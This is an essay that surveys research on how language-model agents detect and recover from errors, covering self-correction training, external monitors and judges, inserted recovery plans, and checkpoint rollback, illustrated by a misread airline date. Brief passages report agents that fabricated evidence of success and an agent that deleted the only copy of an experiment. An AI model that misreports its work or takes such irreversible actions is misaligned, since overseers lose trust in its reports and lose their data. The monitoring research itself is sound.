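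The procedure deleted the faulty step and had PaLM 2 continue from the point before it, without telling the model what was wrong. The result therefore supports returning to an earlier state at least as much as it supports self-correction. It does show that the model lacked error detection. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested detection by giving models the reference solution next to a student's wrong one. According to its full title, the models failed "even when allowed to peek into the solution".

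Tyen and colleagues also found some evidence that models can learn to locate mistakes. They trained a smaller version of PaLM 2 on four of five kinds of puzzle and tested it on the fifth. In four of the five combinations, it beat the larger model, which had only seen examples in its prompt. But its accuracy was still between 6% and 38%, and their simulations suggested that the repair procedure would need 60% to 70% to work well.

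### Rewarding a better second attempt

The models in these experiments had no special training in correcting themselves. Kumar and colleagues tested whether such training would change the result, using Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems. After the model answered, they told it that there might be an error in its solution and asked it to correct the error if there was one. Before training, it got 52.6% right on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second.

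Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The examples came from the model's own work and were either successful corrections or wrong answers paired with right ones. The best version scored only 1.8 points higher on its second attempt than on its first. One problem was that training changed the model's mistakes, so it became better at correcting the old mistakes in the examples but worse at correcting the ones it now made. The other was what they call behavior collapse, where the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then leave it unchanged.

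Reinforcement learning solves the first problem because the model practices on its own current mistakes. But ordinary reinforcement learning collapsed too. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward for the second attempt either by fixing a wrong first answer or by repeating a right one, and repeating is easier to learn.

Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model can therefore gain only by making the second attempt better than the first. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, with a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the second attempt earns

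r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, chosen here for illustration, the rewards are as follows:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward without bonus | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −2 |

Fixing an answer now earns more than repeating one, and spoiling an answer costs something.

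After this training, the model got 60.0% of problems right on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. The change between attempts went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Most of the improvement, 14.4 points, came from a drop in the share of problems on which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one, from 15.8% to 1.4%. The share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, and about 85% of wrong first answers stayed wrong.

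Wu and colleagues' limit is the accuracy above which another round of repair is expected to do harm. It was about 24% for the untrained model, far below that model's actual accuracy, and about 86% for the trained model.

In programming, more of the gain came from fixing incorrect programs. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short programming problems and tested it on another, HumanEval. After training, its accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second. It fixed an incorrect first program on 15.2% of the problems, compared with 7.9% before training, so the skill carried over to new problems of a similar kind.

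Huang and colleagues also argued that self-correction should beat other uses of the same amount of compute, such as taking a majority vote among independent answers. SCoRe does this on MATH. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote among independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the 32 for corrections raised it by 10.5.

SCoRe needs an answer key throughout training, though not when the model is in use. The model learns to judge its own work from many external checks of its answers, which are easy to get for math and short programs. An airline would have to find a similar way to check whether its model had misread a date. Kumar and colleagues also trained only one round of correction, so further rounds may work less well.

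### Checking within a reasoning trace

In SCoRe, the model makes a second attempt when instructed to, but a reasoning model can try again without an instruction. Before it answers, it may try one approach, flag a step as possibly wrong, return to an earlier point in the argument and take another route. This backtracking within a reasoning trace differs from a rollback because the abandoned steps stay in the context, and the model has to disregard them.

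Reinforcement learning can encourage such checks without any labeled examples of them. If the reward depends on the final answer, a trace in which the model corrects a mistake receives a higher reward than one in which it leaves the mistake in place. But a trace that was correct throughout and ends with a check confirming the answer also receives the full reward. The same ambiguity led to collapse in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, and it means that a trace with many checks may contain few corrections.

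Only a comparison of the answers before and after reflection shows whether a model corrected its answer or just confirmed it. In the prompting experiments, models mostly confirmed their answers, as when ChatGPT replied "everything looks good." Supervised training could make this worse. When Kumar and colleagues added training examples in which both attempts were right, one of their models stopped changing wrong answers to right ones or right answers to wrong ones, so its second attempts scored the same as its first.

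Inserting a known error into a trace gives a more direct test. The models in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* openly corrected about a quarter of such errors, but they sometimes recovered from one without mentioning it, so the text of a trace can understate or exaggerate correction. Sinha and colleagues' test, in which thinking models withstood wrong totals, is weaker evidence because those models probably never had to find a mistake.

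### Training agents on bad states

An agent's mistake changes files, bookings or settings, so rewriting the answer isn't enough. Three studies from October 2026 look at whether models can recover from such mistakes.

Bang and colleagues tested whether computer-use agents can return to a sound state after making errors. They took runs in which an agent had succeeded, diverted the agent partway through into an erroneous state, and let it continue. They counted a recovery if the screen matched the earlier state and replaying the rest of the original run still completed the task. The second condition catches damage that a screenshot would not show, such as a changed settings file.

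Without help, the agents rarely recovered. When the researchers explicitly told an agent to recover and gave it a picture of the state to restore and some context about that state's hidden parts, the success rate rose more than tenfold. Bang and colleagues conclude that the ability is "latent rather than absent". This matches the pattern Tyen and colleagues found in puzzles, since the instruction alerts agents to errors they had failed to detect. The test may also be somewhat harsh on agents without the instruction, because an agent that finished the task another way, without restoring the earlier state, would presumably not count as having recovered.

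If the ability is latent, training might bring it out. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to handle faulty tools and corrections from users. They built 557 simulated services whose tools failed in ways drawn from 24,510 real error returns. Nine models attempted tasks in these services, and an analyzer model compared successful and failed attempts at the same task to extract short recovery rules.

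Dong and colleagues then restored the environment to the moment of an agent's first error, added the relevant rule to the prompt and let the model continue. They kept continuations that completed the task and deleted the rule from the stored example, so that the model would learn to act as if the rule were still in the prompt. In other examples, the task restarted from the beginning or a simulated user gave the correction. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, and some of the runs included tool failures.

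AgentNoiseBench adds tool and user disturbances to two existing benchmarks. Training raised the small model's overall score on it from 12.3% to 29.1%, while prompting the same model in the style of Reflexion reached only 13.7%. But much of the improvement reflects better general performance on the tasks. On the customer-service half of the benchmark, the model's score without disturbances rose from 26.2% to 62.1%. Tool failures reduced the original model's score on that half by 46% and the trained model's by 38%, a modest gain in robustness. The gain was larger on the other half, where the loss shrank from 71% to 46%.

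The test disturbances were tool failures and difficult users, the same two kinds of trouble the training covered, although Dong and colleagues describe them as unseen in training. A rival method that exposed the model to noisy runs without any recovery rules reached 25.9%, so practice under bad conditions may account for most of the benefit. The injected tool failures came from error returns, so this is mainly evidence about explicit faults rather than errors like the misread date, which produces no error return.

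*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used mistakes closer to that one. It ran six computer-use agents on long tasks that span several applications and collected the failures. Planning and perception errors, such as choosing records from the wrong year, made up 57% of the original mistakes. The median mistake took 17 steps to become visible. In each test, an agent took over a failed run up to 25 steps after the mistake, without being told that anything was wrong.

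None of the six agents, including those based on GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, noticed more than 44.0% of the inherited errors at any takeover point. None completed more than 25.5% of the tasks, even when one success in three tries counted as completing a task.

To train recovery, Hu and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B hints and had it continue from such failures. The first hint identified the wrong step. If the model still failed, later hints added the conflicting evidence and the affected data. If it failed even with all the hints, a stronger teacher model took over. As in *Agent-Reflex*, they kept only continuations verified by a program, and they removed the hints before training. This produced about 8,600 examples.

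On new tasks, the trained model noticed 35.2% of errors, up from 19.9%, and its average score for completed parts of the task rose from 5.0% to 16.1%. It also recovered from other agents' mistakes. When it took over Kimi-K3's failed runs soon after the mistake, it did better than Kimi-K3 itself, which is a much stronger model on ordinary tasks. Training also helped on runs that started without an error. On Odysseys, a benchmark that was not a source of training tasks, success in at least one of three tries rose from 24.1% to 34.9%. The training examples also show how to finish long tasks, so some of the improvement probably reflects general skill. Still, the errors tested were real mistakes in planning and perception, and the gain on them is the best evidence so far that training can improve recovery from silent errors.

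One objection would remain even with better training. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) points out that the misinterpretation behind a failure can also shape the assistant's attempts to diagnose it. An agent that has taken 7/8 to mean 8 July may reread the customer's message and see 8 July again. The paper therefore assigns repair to a separate controller.

### What this view predicts

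If recovery belongs inside the model, better models should need less external error handling. They make fewer errors, which already makes an external check less worthwhile, and they should also catch more of the errors they do make. Some older results fit this. GPT-4 located mistakes far more often than GPT-3.5 did, and its accuracy on common-sense questions fell much less when it was asked to review its answers.

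Kimi-K3 completes 66.9% of tasks from the benchmark behind *CUA-Recovery* when it starts from scratch with three tries, yet it detected at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. Evidently, a model that gets better at tasks doesn't automatically get better at recovery. But failed runs tend to leave out the errors that an agent repaired. As a model improves, the errors left in its failed runs are increasingly ones it can't detect, so its detection rate on them could fall even while its recovery across all runs improves.

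A fairer test would run successive models on the same tasks, with and without the same external checker or rollback. If the view is right, these aids will help less with each generation, both for silent errors like the misread date and for errors that a tool reports with a message.

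## The case for a checker outside the agent

Once the airline's agent has noted 8 July, it judges its later work by that date. It asks for flights on 8 July, receives them and finds nothing wrong. An external checker can start from the customer's message instead of the agent's notes. People who favor external checkers can accept that models sometimes correct themselves, since they object only to making the agent the sole judge of its own steps.

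A checker may have information that the agent lacks, such as the result of a test or the current contents of a database. Using a separate checker also makes false claims of success less dangerous. An agent that fabricates evidence of success, as some did in Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, can accept its own fabrication if it also decides when the task is finished. The harness in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) therefore limits the model to proposing plans. Code outside the model tests each plan, decides whether to accept it and counts the attempts.

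An outside checker is also practical because a company can add or replace it without changing the agent. Kim and colleagues assume that the agent's parameters and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) are fixed. Companies tune these prompts across many workflows and would have to retest them all after a change.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* offers some evidence that outside feedback matters more than an agent's ability to notice its own mistakes. Agents that fixed software bugs overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Agents on command-line tasks usually noticed their mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. The paper attributes this difference to the tests that come with bug-fixing tasks, which expose mistakes and confirm repairs. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so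 the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the tests.

### What each checker can see

A checker can only catch errors that show up in what it sees. The table applies this to the misread date.

| Checker | What it sees | Would it catch "8 July"? |
|---|---|---|
| Program that tests a result | The result, and the rules or tests someone has supplied | No, because the flights match the search |
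| Validator that names alternatives | The agent's proposed action and the actions possible at that point | No, because 8 July is a valid travel date |
| Second model that reads the run | The conversation, and sometimes the tool calls and their results | Possibly, if it notices that "7/8" has two readings |
| Person | Whatever the system displays | Yes, if the customer sees the date before she agrees |

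People still catch many of the errors that automatic checks miss. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites a report on an agent system in commercial use, where a person reading the output was the first to catch 70% of the silent failures. But nobody can read every run when some have 200 steps, so most research concerns the other three kinds of checker.

### Programs that test a tool's result

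Panthi and Abdelfattah built a monitor for silent tool faults, such as a negative price or an error page that arrives in the format of a normal result. It works as follows:

1. A program reads records of fault-free runs on other tasks and extracts rules that held every time. For example, the price was always positive, or the flight number in the result always matched the one in the request.
2. While the agent works, the program compares each tool result with the rules for that tool.
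3. If a result breaks a rule, the program leaves it unchanged but attaches a note. The note names the broken rule and lists tools that the agent could use to recover, including the same tool again.
4. The agent decides what to do and may ignore the note.

Extracting 15,041 rules from 400 tasks took less than two seconds and no calls to a language model.

The main test used ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in which tools fail. Four models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families each attempted 80 difficult tasks with and without the monitor, and every task contained a silent fault. The monitor raised the success rate from 10.9% (35 of 320 runs) to 28.1% (90 of 320). It turned 62 failures into successes and 7 successes into failures. A fifth model, MiniMax M3, went from 5 successes to 20 in a separate set of 80 pairs of runs. After about half of the monitor's notes, the agent switched to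 one of the listed substitutes in its next step.

The experiment also tested whether the agents could have done this alone. Every agent's system prompt, with or without the monitor, already included an instruction to consider whether tool results were coherent and usable. Panthi and Abdelfattah also let the two DeepSeek models reason at length before acting. At least for these faults, reasoning at length did not replace the monitor's signal. Without the monitor, the two models together completed 27 of 160 tasks whether or not they reasoned first. With the monitor, they completed 50 without reasoning first and 55 when they did.

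The monitor helps most when a fault would otherwise stop the agent from finishing. DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted 50 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with each of two faults. When an order had an impossible status, the monitor raised the number of completed tasks from 6 to 20. When a payment did not match the total for the items, the agent completed 35 tasks with or without the monitor, although nine tasks changed from failure to success and nine from success to failure.

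Both benchmarks used only the kinds of faults that the rules could express. To get a less favorable sample, the researchers had an author who had not seen the rules write faults based on a published list of real incidents. The monitor detected about 46% of these faults, compared with about 80% in an earlier audit on ToolMaze. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text. Success rates did not change, partly because about two-thirds of the runs succeeded despite the fault.

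### Feedback that names the alternatives

To find out which part of the note helps, Panthi and Abdelfattah ran the two DeepSeek models on 57 more tasks and attached a general warning to every tool result, faulty or not. The agents completed 29 of 114 tasks without a warning, 30 with a warning that left out the list of recovery tools, and 43 with a warning that included it. In another control, where both notes included the list, naming the broken rule did no better than a general caution. These tests were too small to detect differences smaller than about 18 percentage points, so the details of the note may still matter somewhat.

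If attaching a list to every result helps, some of the benefit does not depend on detecting faults. In a separate comparison on the same 57 tasks, agents completed 26 without warnings, 33 when the warning appeared only at detected faults, and 46 when it appeared every time. Constant warnings did better partly because the detector found no fault in 9 of the tasks. Still, much of the gain in ToolMaze may come from telling agents which other tools can do the same job. Every task contained a fault, so the comparison does not measure any harm from constant warnings when nothing is wrong.

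Ray and Goyal found the same pattern in TextWorld, which generates text adventure games. Each of their 50 games had three rooms, four objects and a two-step goal. The model submitted a plan of up to four commands, and a validator ran it from the start of the game. If a command was impossible, the model received feedback and could submit a new plan, with four attempts in total. The table gives the number of games each model solved.

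| Feedback after an impossible command | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Error message only | 14 | 8 |
| Location of the failure and the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus possible commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, plus possible commands, in labeled fields | 36 | 29 |

In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The short error message showed only that this command was not possible. The full feedback listed 12 possible commands, including the exact wording for taking the spork from the chest, and the model won the game with its next plan.

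Better feedback helped Qwen more than extra attempts did. In a subset of 15 games, it solved 4 when given only the error message, whether it had four attempts or eight. When given the full feedback, it solved 11 with four attempts and 12 with eight.

In such small games, a list of at most 12 commands may contain the winning move, so the validator does part of the model's work. Most real tasks have no complete list of valid next actions. The result also does not hold everywhere. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites a study of agents that write database queries, in which raw error messages worked about as well as detailed feedback. The paper's own experiments show that where feedback is placed in the context also matters.

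Ray and Goyal also checked what happens when a validator misses the error. Qwen's first program for each of 15 programming tasks passed the one test the validator ran, so the model never received feedback. One of those programs failed the full set of tests. The airline agent's search for 8 July would get past a validator in the same way.

### A second model that reads the run

Unlike a rule about a single tool result, a model can read a whole run and compare its parts. Wang and colleagues estimate that a set of controls, including independent judges, would have reached the error in most of their failed runs. That estimate assumes a judge would recognize the evidence in front of it.

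*Locating Hidden Failures* tested this assumption. It introduced TRAVERSE, a collection of 1,423 runs in which people marked the first mistake. It then measured how often six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could find that mistake. The highest accuracy was 26.8% on failed bug-fixing runs and 32.3% on failed command-line runs, and accuracy fell on longer runs. The models did better when they only had to decide whether a run had gone wrong, but each either flagged too many sound runs or missed too many bad ones.

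The scoring is strict because only the exact step counts as correct, and a judge that points to the step after the mistake might still prompt a repair. But the location is clear enough that two people working independently agreed well on it (0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Scout, with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 runs in which every step had a label. It first learned to imitate written analyses that matched the labels, and then improved through reinforcement learning. The reward had to prevent an easy shortcut. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and R_i the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. If the reward were the average of the two, a model could earn 0.5 by labeling every step correct and catching nothing. The researchers multiplied them instead, so that this strategy earns no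 credit for its step labels. For a failed run, the full reward is

0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V

where V is 1 if Scout recognizes that the run went wrong and 0 otherwise. The second term gives the model something to learn from before it can locate any mistakes.

*Locating Hidden Failures* reports that Scout located mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges, even in biological data analysis, which was not part of its training. When Scout chose among several finished attempts at the same task, the success rate on Terminal-Bench rose by 8.4 points to 90.2%. The gains were smaller on a set of software bugs (2.4 points, to 78.0%) and on the biology tasks (3.1 points, to 53.2%). These results show that training can improve the ability to locate mistakes, but not that Scout can rescue a run in progress. The method also needs several complete attempts per task (five on Terminal-Bench and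 sixteen on the biology tasks), so it cannot be used when each attempt has real effects, such as an airline charging a customer's card.

Reading the run can also reveal harm that a test of the final result would miss. In one run that passed its test, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. An audit of all the runs found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible. A simple search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

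### Reasoning Inception

Kim and colleagues use a second model during the conversation rather than after it. In their method, Reasoning Inception (ReIn), the following happens each time the customer sends a message:

1. A separate language model, the inception module, receives the visible dialogue, a list of the agent's tools, definitions of known error types and a recovery plan for each type.
2. The module decides whether one of these errors is present. If not, the agent continues as usual.
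3. If there is an error, the module selects the matching recovery plan and adapts it to the conversation in a short passage of reasoning.
4. The harness inserts this passage into the agent's context as if the agent had just recorded it as a thought.
5. The agent chooses its next action with the plan in its context and carries on until it replies to the customer.

The module does not receive the agent's tool calls, including the search for 8 July, so it would have to detect from the customer's message that "7/8" has two meanings.

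Kim and colleagues defined six types of user error. They left two out of the module's instructions to test whether it could handle unfamiliar ones.

| Error type | Example | Recovery plan |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear reference | Adding bags to "that trip" when the customer has several | File an internal report |
| Multiple interpretations | "Upgrade it", which could refer to different changes | File an internal report |
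| Contradiction (left out) | Keeping a thermostat and also exchanging it | File an internal report |
| Unsupported action | Choosing an aisle seat in advance | Transfer to a human |
| Unsupported parameter | Adding priority boarding to a flight change | Transfer to a human |
| Unsupported domain (left out) | Asking the airline for a weather forecast | Transfer to a human |

The test cases came from τ-bench. After removing unsuitable or badly annotated tasks, Kim and colleagues kept 27 of 50 airline sessions and 71 of 115 retail sessions. They adapted each of the 98 sessions to every error type, which gave 588 contexts. Each context starts with three scripted messages. In the ambiguous cases, these are a flawed request, a mistaken reply from the agent and a vague complaint such as "That's not what I meant." In the unsupported cases, the third message asks whether the service is available.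 A language model then played the customer.

The agents were Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5, both several generations old by late 2026. Both models also served as inception modules, along with Mistral Large 2, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 3B.

Without ReIn, the agents almost never succeeded on ambiguous requests and succeeded on about 20% of unsupported ones. All five modules raised these rates, and the gains extended to the two error types missing from their instructions. But success could still be rare. With Sonnet 3.7 as both agent and module, three repetitions of the 27 airline sessions where the request had multiple interpretations produced 5, 7 and 7 successes (18.5%, 25.9% and 25.9%).

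The near-zero baseline partly reflects the definition of success. For an ambiguous request, the agent had to fulfill the customer's goal and also file an internal report with a tool that Kim and colleagues created for the study. The tool only adds text to a log. An agent that clarified the request and did everything the customer wanted would still fail if it filed no report. Unsupported requests called for a transfer to a human, which was already part of τ-bench and mentioned in the agent's system prompt. This probably explains their higher baseline. Some of ReIn's gain therefore comes from getting the agent to follow a new procedure.

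Some of the recorded failures look like reasonable service. In one, the module detected that a customer had asked both to keep and to exchange a thermostat. The agent apologized and began to verify the customer's account, but it did not file a report. In another, a customer who felt ill wanted to change her flight, but her ticket did not allow changes. Instead of transferring her to a human, the agent let her choose between a transfer and an insured cancellation, and she chose to cancel.

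The inserted passage had no effect without a recovery tool. When Kim and colleagues replaced the report with an instruction to begin the reply with "Sorry for the inconvenience", the success rate was 0%. Their explanation is that models learn to give instructions in the system prompt the highest priority and those in tool output the lowest, because attackers can hide instructions there. The inserted passage counts as tool output. A single phrase is weak evidence for a general rule, but the result fits the ToolMaze controls, where a warning without a list of usable tools had almost no effect.

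The 3B module produced smaller gains than the larger ones, which Kim and colleagues attribute to weaker detection. Every turn they targeted contained an error. Sonnet 3.7 flagged 96% to 100% of these turns, depending on the error type and domain, and the 3B module flagged 81% to 100%. That gap is fairly small, so the 3B module may also have written worse plans.

These rates don't measure false alarms, since a module that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%. In another test on the airline sessions, Sonnet 3.7 could intervene at any turn, and success improved in most scenarios. False alarms therefore did not outweigh the benefits in most of these conversations, though every conversation still began with an error.

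### Does a checker need information that the agent lacks?

A second model may misread the same message in the same way as the agent. Suppose a checker misses every error that comes from a shared misreading and detects 60% of the rest. If half of the agent's errors come from shared misreadings, the checker detects only 30% of all errors. For the 50-step agent with a 2% error rate, an 80% repair rate and no false alarms, reducing detection from 60% to 30% lowers the chance of success from 59% to 46%. Without any check, the chance is 36%.

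The results for ordinary judges support this worry. The six judges in *Locating Hidden Failures* were given the whole run and mostly failed to find the first mistake. Panthi and Abdelfattah also tested a version of an earlier method in which a second DeepSeek model reviews each tool call before the agent makes it. On 80 tasks with each of two models, the agents completed 29 of 160 without help, 35 with the reviewer and 53 with the monitor. Panthi and Abdelfattah had to adapt the reviewer to different models, and a better-tuned one might help more.

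ReIn is a partial counterexample, because it helped even when the agent and the module were the same model and the module saw less of the run. The module had definitions of errors and recovery plans, so Kim and colleagues also tested giving the agent the same material in its system prompt. They also tried Self-Refine, in which the agent used that material to criticize and revise its own reply. Both methods beat the baseline, but ReIn did better than either. A separate reading with a narrow question can evidently help even without more information, although this comparison used only Sonnet 3.7.

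Scout also had no extra information about the runs it judged, but it had learned from thousands of labeled steps. A checker can therefore work from the same information as the agent, but it needs something else the agent lacks, such as a rule, a narrower question or training on known mistakes. Asking another general-purpose model to review the work is the weakest form of outside check.

### False alarms and cost

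False alarms matter most when faults are rare. In the ToolMaze audit, the monitor caught 79.6% of silent faults and flagged 1.39% of sound results. At those rates, about 46% of its alarms would be false if 2% of all tool results were faulty, and about 90% if 0.2% were. The monitor also flagged 0.8% of recorded responses from 427 public tools, and some of those flagged responses contained real errors.

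Panthi and Abdelfattah try to make alarms harmless by leaving the original result and all possible actions available. This mostly worked. Agents completed 74 of 114 fault-free tasks both with and without the monitor. However, five tasks succeeded only with it and five only without it, so the monitor can still hurt individual runs.

These numbers also allow a cautious estimate of when the monitor is worth using. At the unfavorable ends of the confidence intervals, it adds 11.25 points to the success rate on tasks with a fault and takes away 5.26 on tasks without one. If a share π of tasks contains a fault, the monitor helps on balance when

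11.25π > 5.26(1 − π)

which means that π must exceed about 32%. The best estimate of the loss on fault-free tasks is zero, in which case the monitor helps at any fault rate. An operator therefore has to measure the effect on ordinary tasks, not just on tasks with inserted faults.

Checkers vary widely in cost. The monitor added 7% to the cost of the runs, while the DeepSeek reviewer it was compared with added 498% and rescued far fewer tasks. ReIn needs one extra model call per customer message, much less than reviewing every tool call would take. Better feedback can also offset some of its own cost by reducing the number of calls. In TextWorld, Qwen needed 164 calls for the 50 games with the bare error message and 130 with the most detailed feedback, because it solved more games and stopped sooner.

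It makes sense, then, to run lightweight programs on every result and save models and people for steps that are hard to undo. The airline's agent could do without a second model for most of its ten steps, but before it cancels the customer's old seat in step 8, it would need one to compare the new flight's date with her original message.

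## The case for returning to an earlier state

Suppose a checker catches the wrong date at step 7, just before the airline's agent cancels anything. By then the stored travel date is 8 July, and the agent's context contains a search, a fare comparison and a chosen flight, all for that day. If the agent corrects the date and carries on, it has to find and undo everything that followed from the mistake. Rolling back to a checkpoint from before the mistake removes all of it at once.

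Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentRewind* that in an ordinary run, an agent that recognizes its error can only add corrective actions to what it has already done. If it has overwritten a file, it may have no copy of the original to restore. The wrong text also stays in the context, where it can cause new errors, as in Sinha and colleagues' running totals. A rollback removes both the bad text and the bad files and, unlike a restart, keeps the work done before the mistake.

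A rollback can work even when nobody has understood the error. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao et al., 2026) describes an agent in a text-based simulation that had to put a battery into a box in another room. The agent left the workshop without the battery, then tried to pick it up while in the bedroom. The simulator replied only that no known action matched the command, so the agent assumed that it had used the wrong words. After a rollback to the workshop, the same command worked. Neither the agent nor the model that chose the restore point had recognized that the command failed because the battery was in a different room.

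### What a checkpoint can hold

An agent's state has several parts, and a system needs a different kind of copy for each.

| Part of the state | In the flight example | How to save it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Messages, tool calls and results | A log that the harness keeps |
| Agent's memory | The stored travel date | A copy of the harness's stored data |
| Files | A draft itinerary | A snapshot of the agent's working folder |
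| Running processes | An open session with the booking system | An image of the whole sandbox, including its working memory |
| Databases | The airline's booking records | The same image if the database runs inside the sandbox; otherwise the database needs its own backup |

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 12 agent systems with checkpoints by what they restore. Some restore only the harness's own data, such as messages, progress and pending steps. Others restore the files in a working folder. A third group restores an entire sandbox with its running programs, which takes more time and storage. None restores the state of outside services, such as a payment service or a customer's mailbox.

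Saving files is fairly quick. In *RippleCP* (2026), a study of coding agents, saving a checkpoint took 4.4 seconds on average and restoring one took 9.7 seconds. A compressed checkpoint was about 14 MB and held the project's files and the agent's transcript, but no running processes.

A system without a saved copy can start again and replay the agent's earlier actions, but the result may differ from the original state. If the airline's agent repeats its flight search an hour later, seats may have sold out and prices may have changed. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for error recovery, therefore starts each test from a restored copy. Before the model acts, the benchmark checks the copy against recorded tool outputs, database values and checksums.

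### Why the copies must come from the same moment

Suppose the airline saves the conversation and the travel date separately. After the customer has agreed to the flight at step 7, someone notices the mistake and restores only the saved date, to its state before step 3. The agent enters 7 August and picks a new flight. The conversation still shows that the customer agreed to the change, so the agent cancels her old seat and charges her card without asking again, even though the flight she agreed to was on 8 July.

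Restoring only the conversation returns the agent to the customer's request but leaves the stored date at 8 July. The agent's context no longer shows that it wrote this date itself, so it may mistake the date for one the airline has already confirmed.

To avoid restoring a mixture of states, every part of a checkpoint must match the same point in the run. *Reliability-aware AI Agent Execution in Collaborative Edge Computing* (2026) calls a checkpoint a "consistent cut" when its context, progress, tool results, files and version information all match. In its design, the system restores a checkpoint only after confirming that every part arrived intact.

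The parts of a checkpoint must match, but that alone doesn't make it safe to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) notes that a consistent snapshot can still contain a document that failed validation or a plan based on outdated assumptions. At step 6, every part of the airline agent's state agrees on 8 July, so restoring the latest checkpoint would bring back the wrong date.

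### What coding tools save and omit

Several coding tools already have checkpoints. The table follows the comparison in *Safe to Resume?* (August 2026). Cline is a coding agent that runs inside a code editor, and Hermes is a general agent that edits files and runs commands. LangGraph is a framework for building agents, and E2B provides cloud sandboxes for agents to work in.

| Tool | When it saves | What it saves | What it omits |
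|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | After file changes and terminal commands, by default | All files in the project folder, linked to a position in the task history | Running processes, installed software, files elsewhere |
| Hermes | Before file changes and commands it recognizes as destructive, once the user turns checkpoints on | Project files, with up to 20 checkpoints per project by default | The same, plus any file over 10 MB by default |
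| LangGraph | After each round of scheduled steps, once the developer turns saving on | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | Files and running programs |
| E2B | When the developer's program requests it | The sandbox's files and working memory, including running processes | Everything outside the sandbox |

Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the coding agents from Anthropic and Google, belong with Cline and Hermes in the group that saves files.

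Agents with checkpoints don't always return the files and the conversation to the same point. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both, so a user can restore earlier files while the history still describes the later ones. Hermes restores the files from whichever checkpoint the user selects but removes only the most recent turn of the conversation. If the user goes back further than that, the agent's context still describes edits that are no longer in the files.

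### REPoT: keeping the verified part of a plan

Mazaheri (2026), in *REPoT*, applies rollback to plans that a program can test before anyone carries them out. REPoT stands for Recoverable Program-of-Thought. In the original Program-of-Thought method, the model writes a short program that prints its answer, here a list of moves that should solve a puzzle. One illegal move makes the whole list fail. REPoT saves the part before that move:

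1. The model writes a program, which prints a complete list of moves.
2. A simulator carries out the moves one at a time until it reaches the goal or an illegal move. This requires no calls to a language model.
3. If a move is illegal, the simulator keeps the moves before it and the state they lead to.
4. A second prompt gives the model this state, the last four valid moves, the moves now possible and the error message. The model writes a new list that starts from there.
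5. The simulator tests the new moves. There is no further repair if they fail.

The main test used 775 puzzles of four kinds, including the Tower of Hanoi and stacking blocks. One baseline was a plain retry, in which the model wrote a completely new plan if its first one failed. Like REPoT, the retry uses at most two model calls, so comparing them shows whether REPoT gains from the checkpoint or just from a second attempt. The figures are percentages of puzzles solved.

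| Model | One plan | Plain retry | REPoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning | 86.3 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning | 81.3 | 84.1 | 87.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning | 83.1 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, without reasoning | 58.7 | 68.0 | 61.4 |

Compared with the retry, only the gain for Gemini and the loss for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning are too large to be chance. Of four open models tested on 120 of the puzzles, only Gemma 4 clearly gained (15 points) and only Nemotron-3 Nano clearly lost (23 points). REPoT needs just 1.11 to 1.39 model calls per puzzle for the models in the table, but a plain retry needs about the same number.

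Mazaheri derives a condition for when repair should win. Let p be the probability that the first plan works, q the probability that it fails but starts with a usable part, and r the probability that repair then succeeds. Let b be the probability that a new plan works after a failed one, and b′ the same probability for failed plans without a usable part. Repair beats a retry if

q(r − b) > (1 − p − q)(b − b′)

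Since b is an average over both kinds of failure, the condition simplifies. On puzzles where the first plan has a usable part, r, the success rate of finishing that plan, must exceed the success rate of a completely new plan. It may not, because legal moves can still lead away from the goal.

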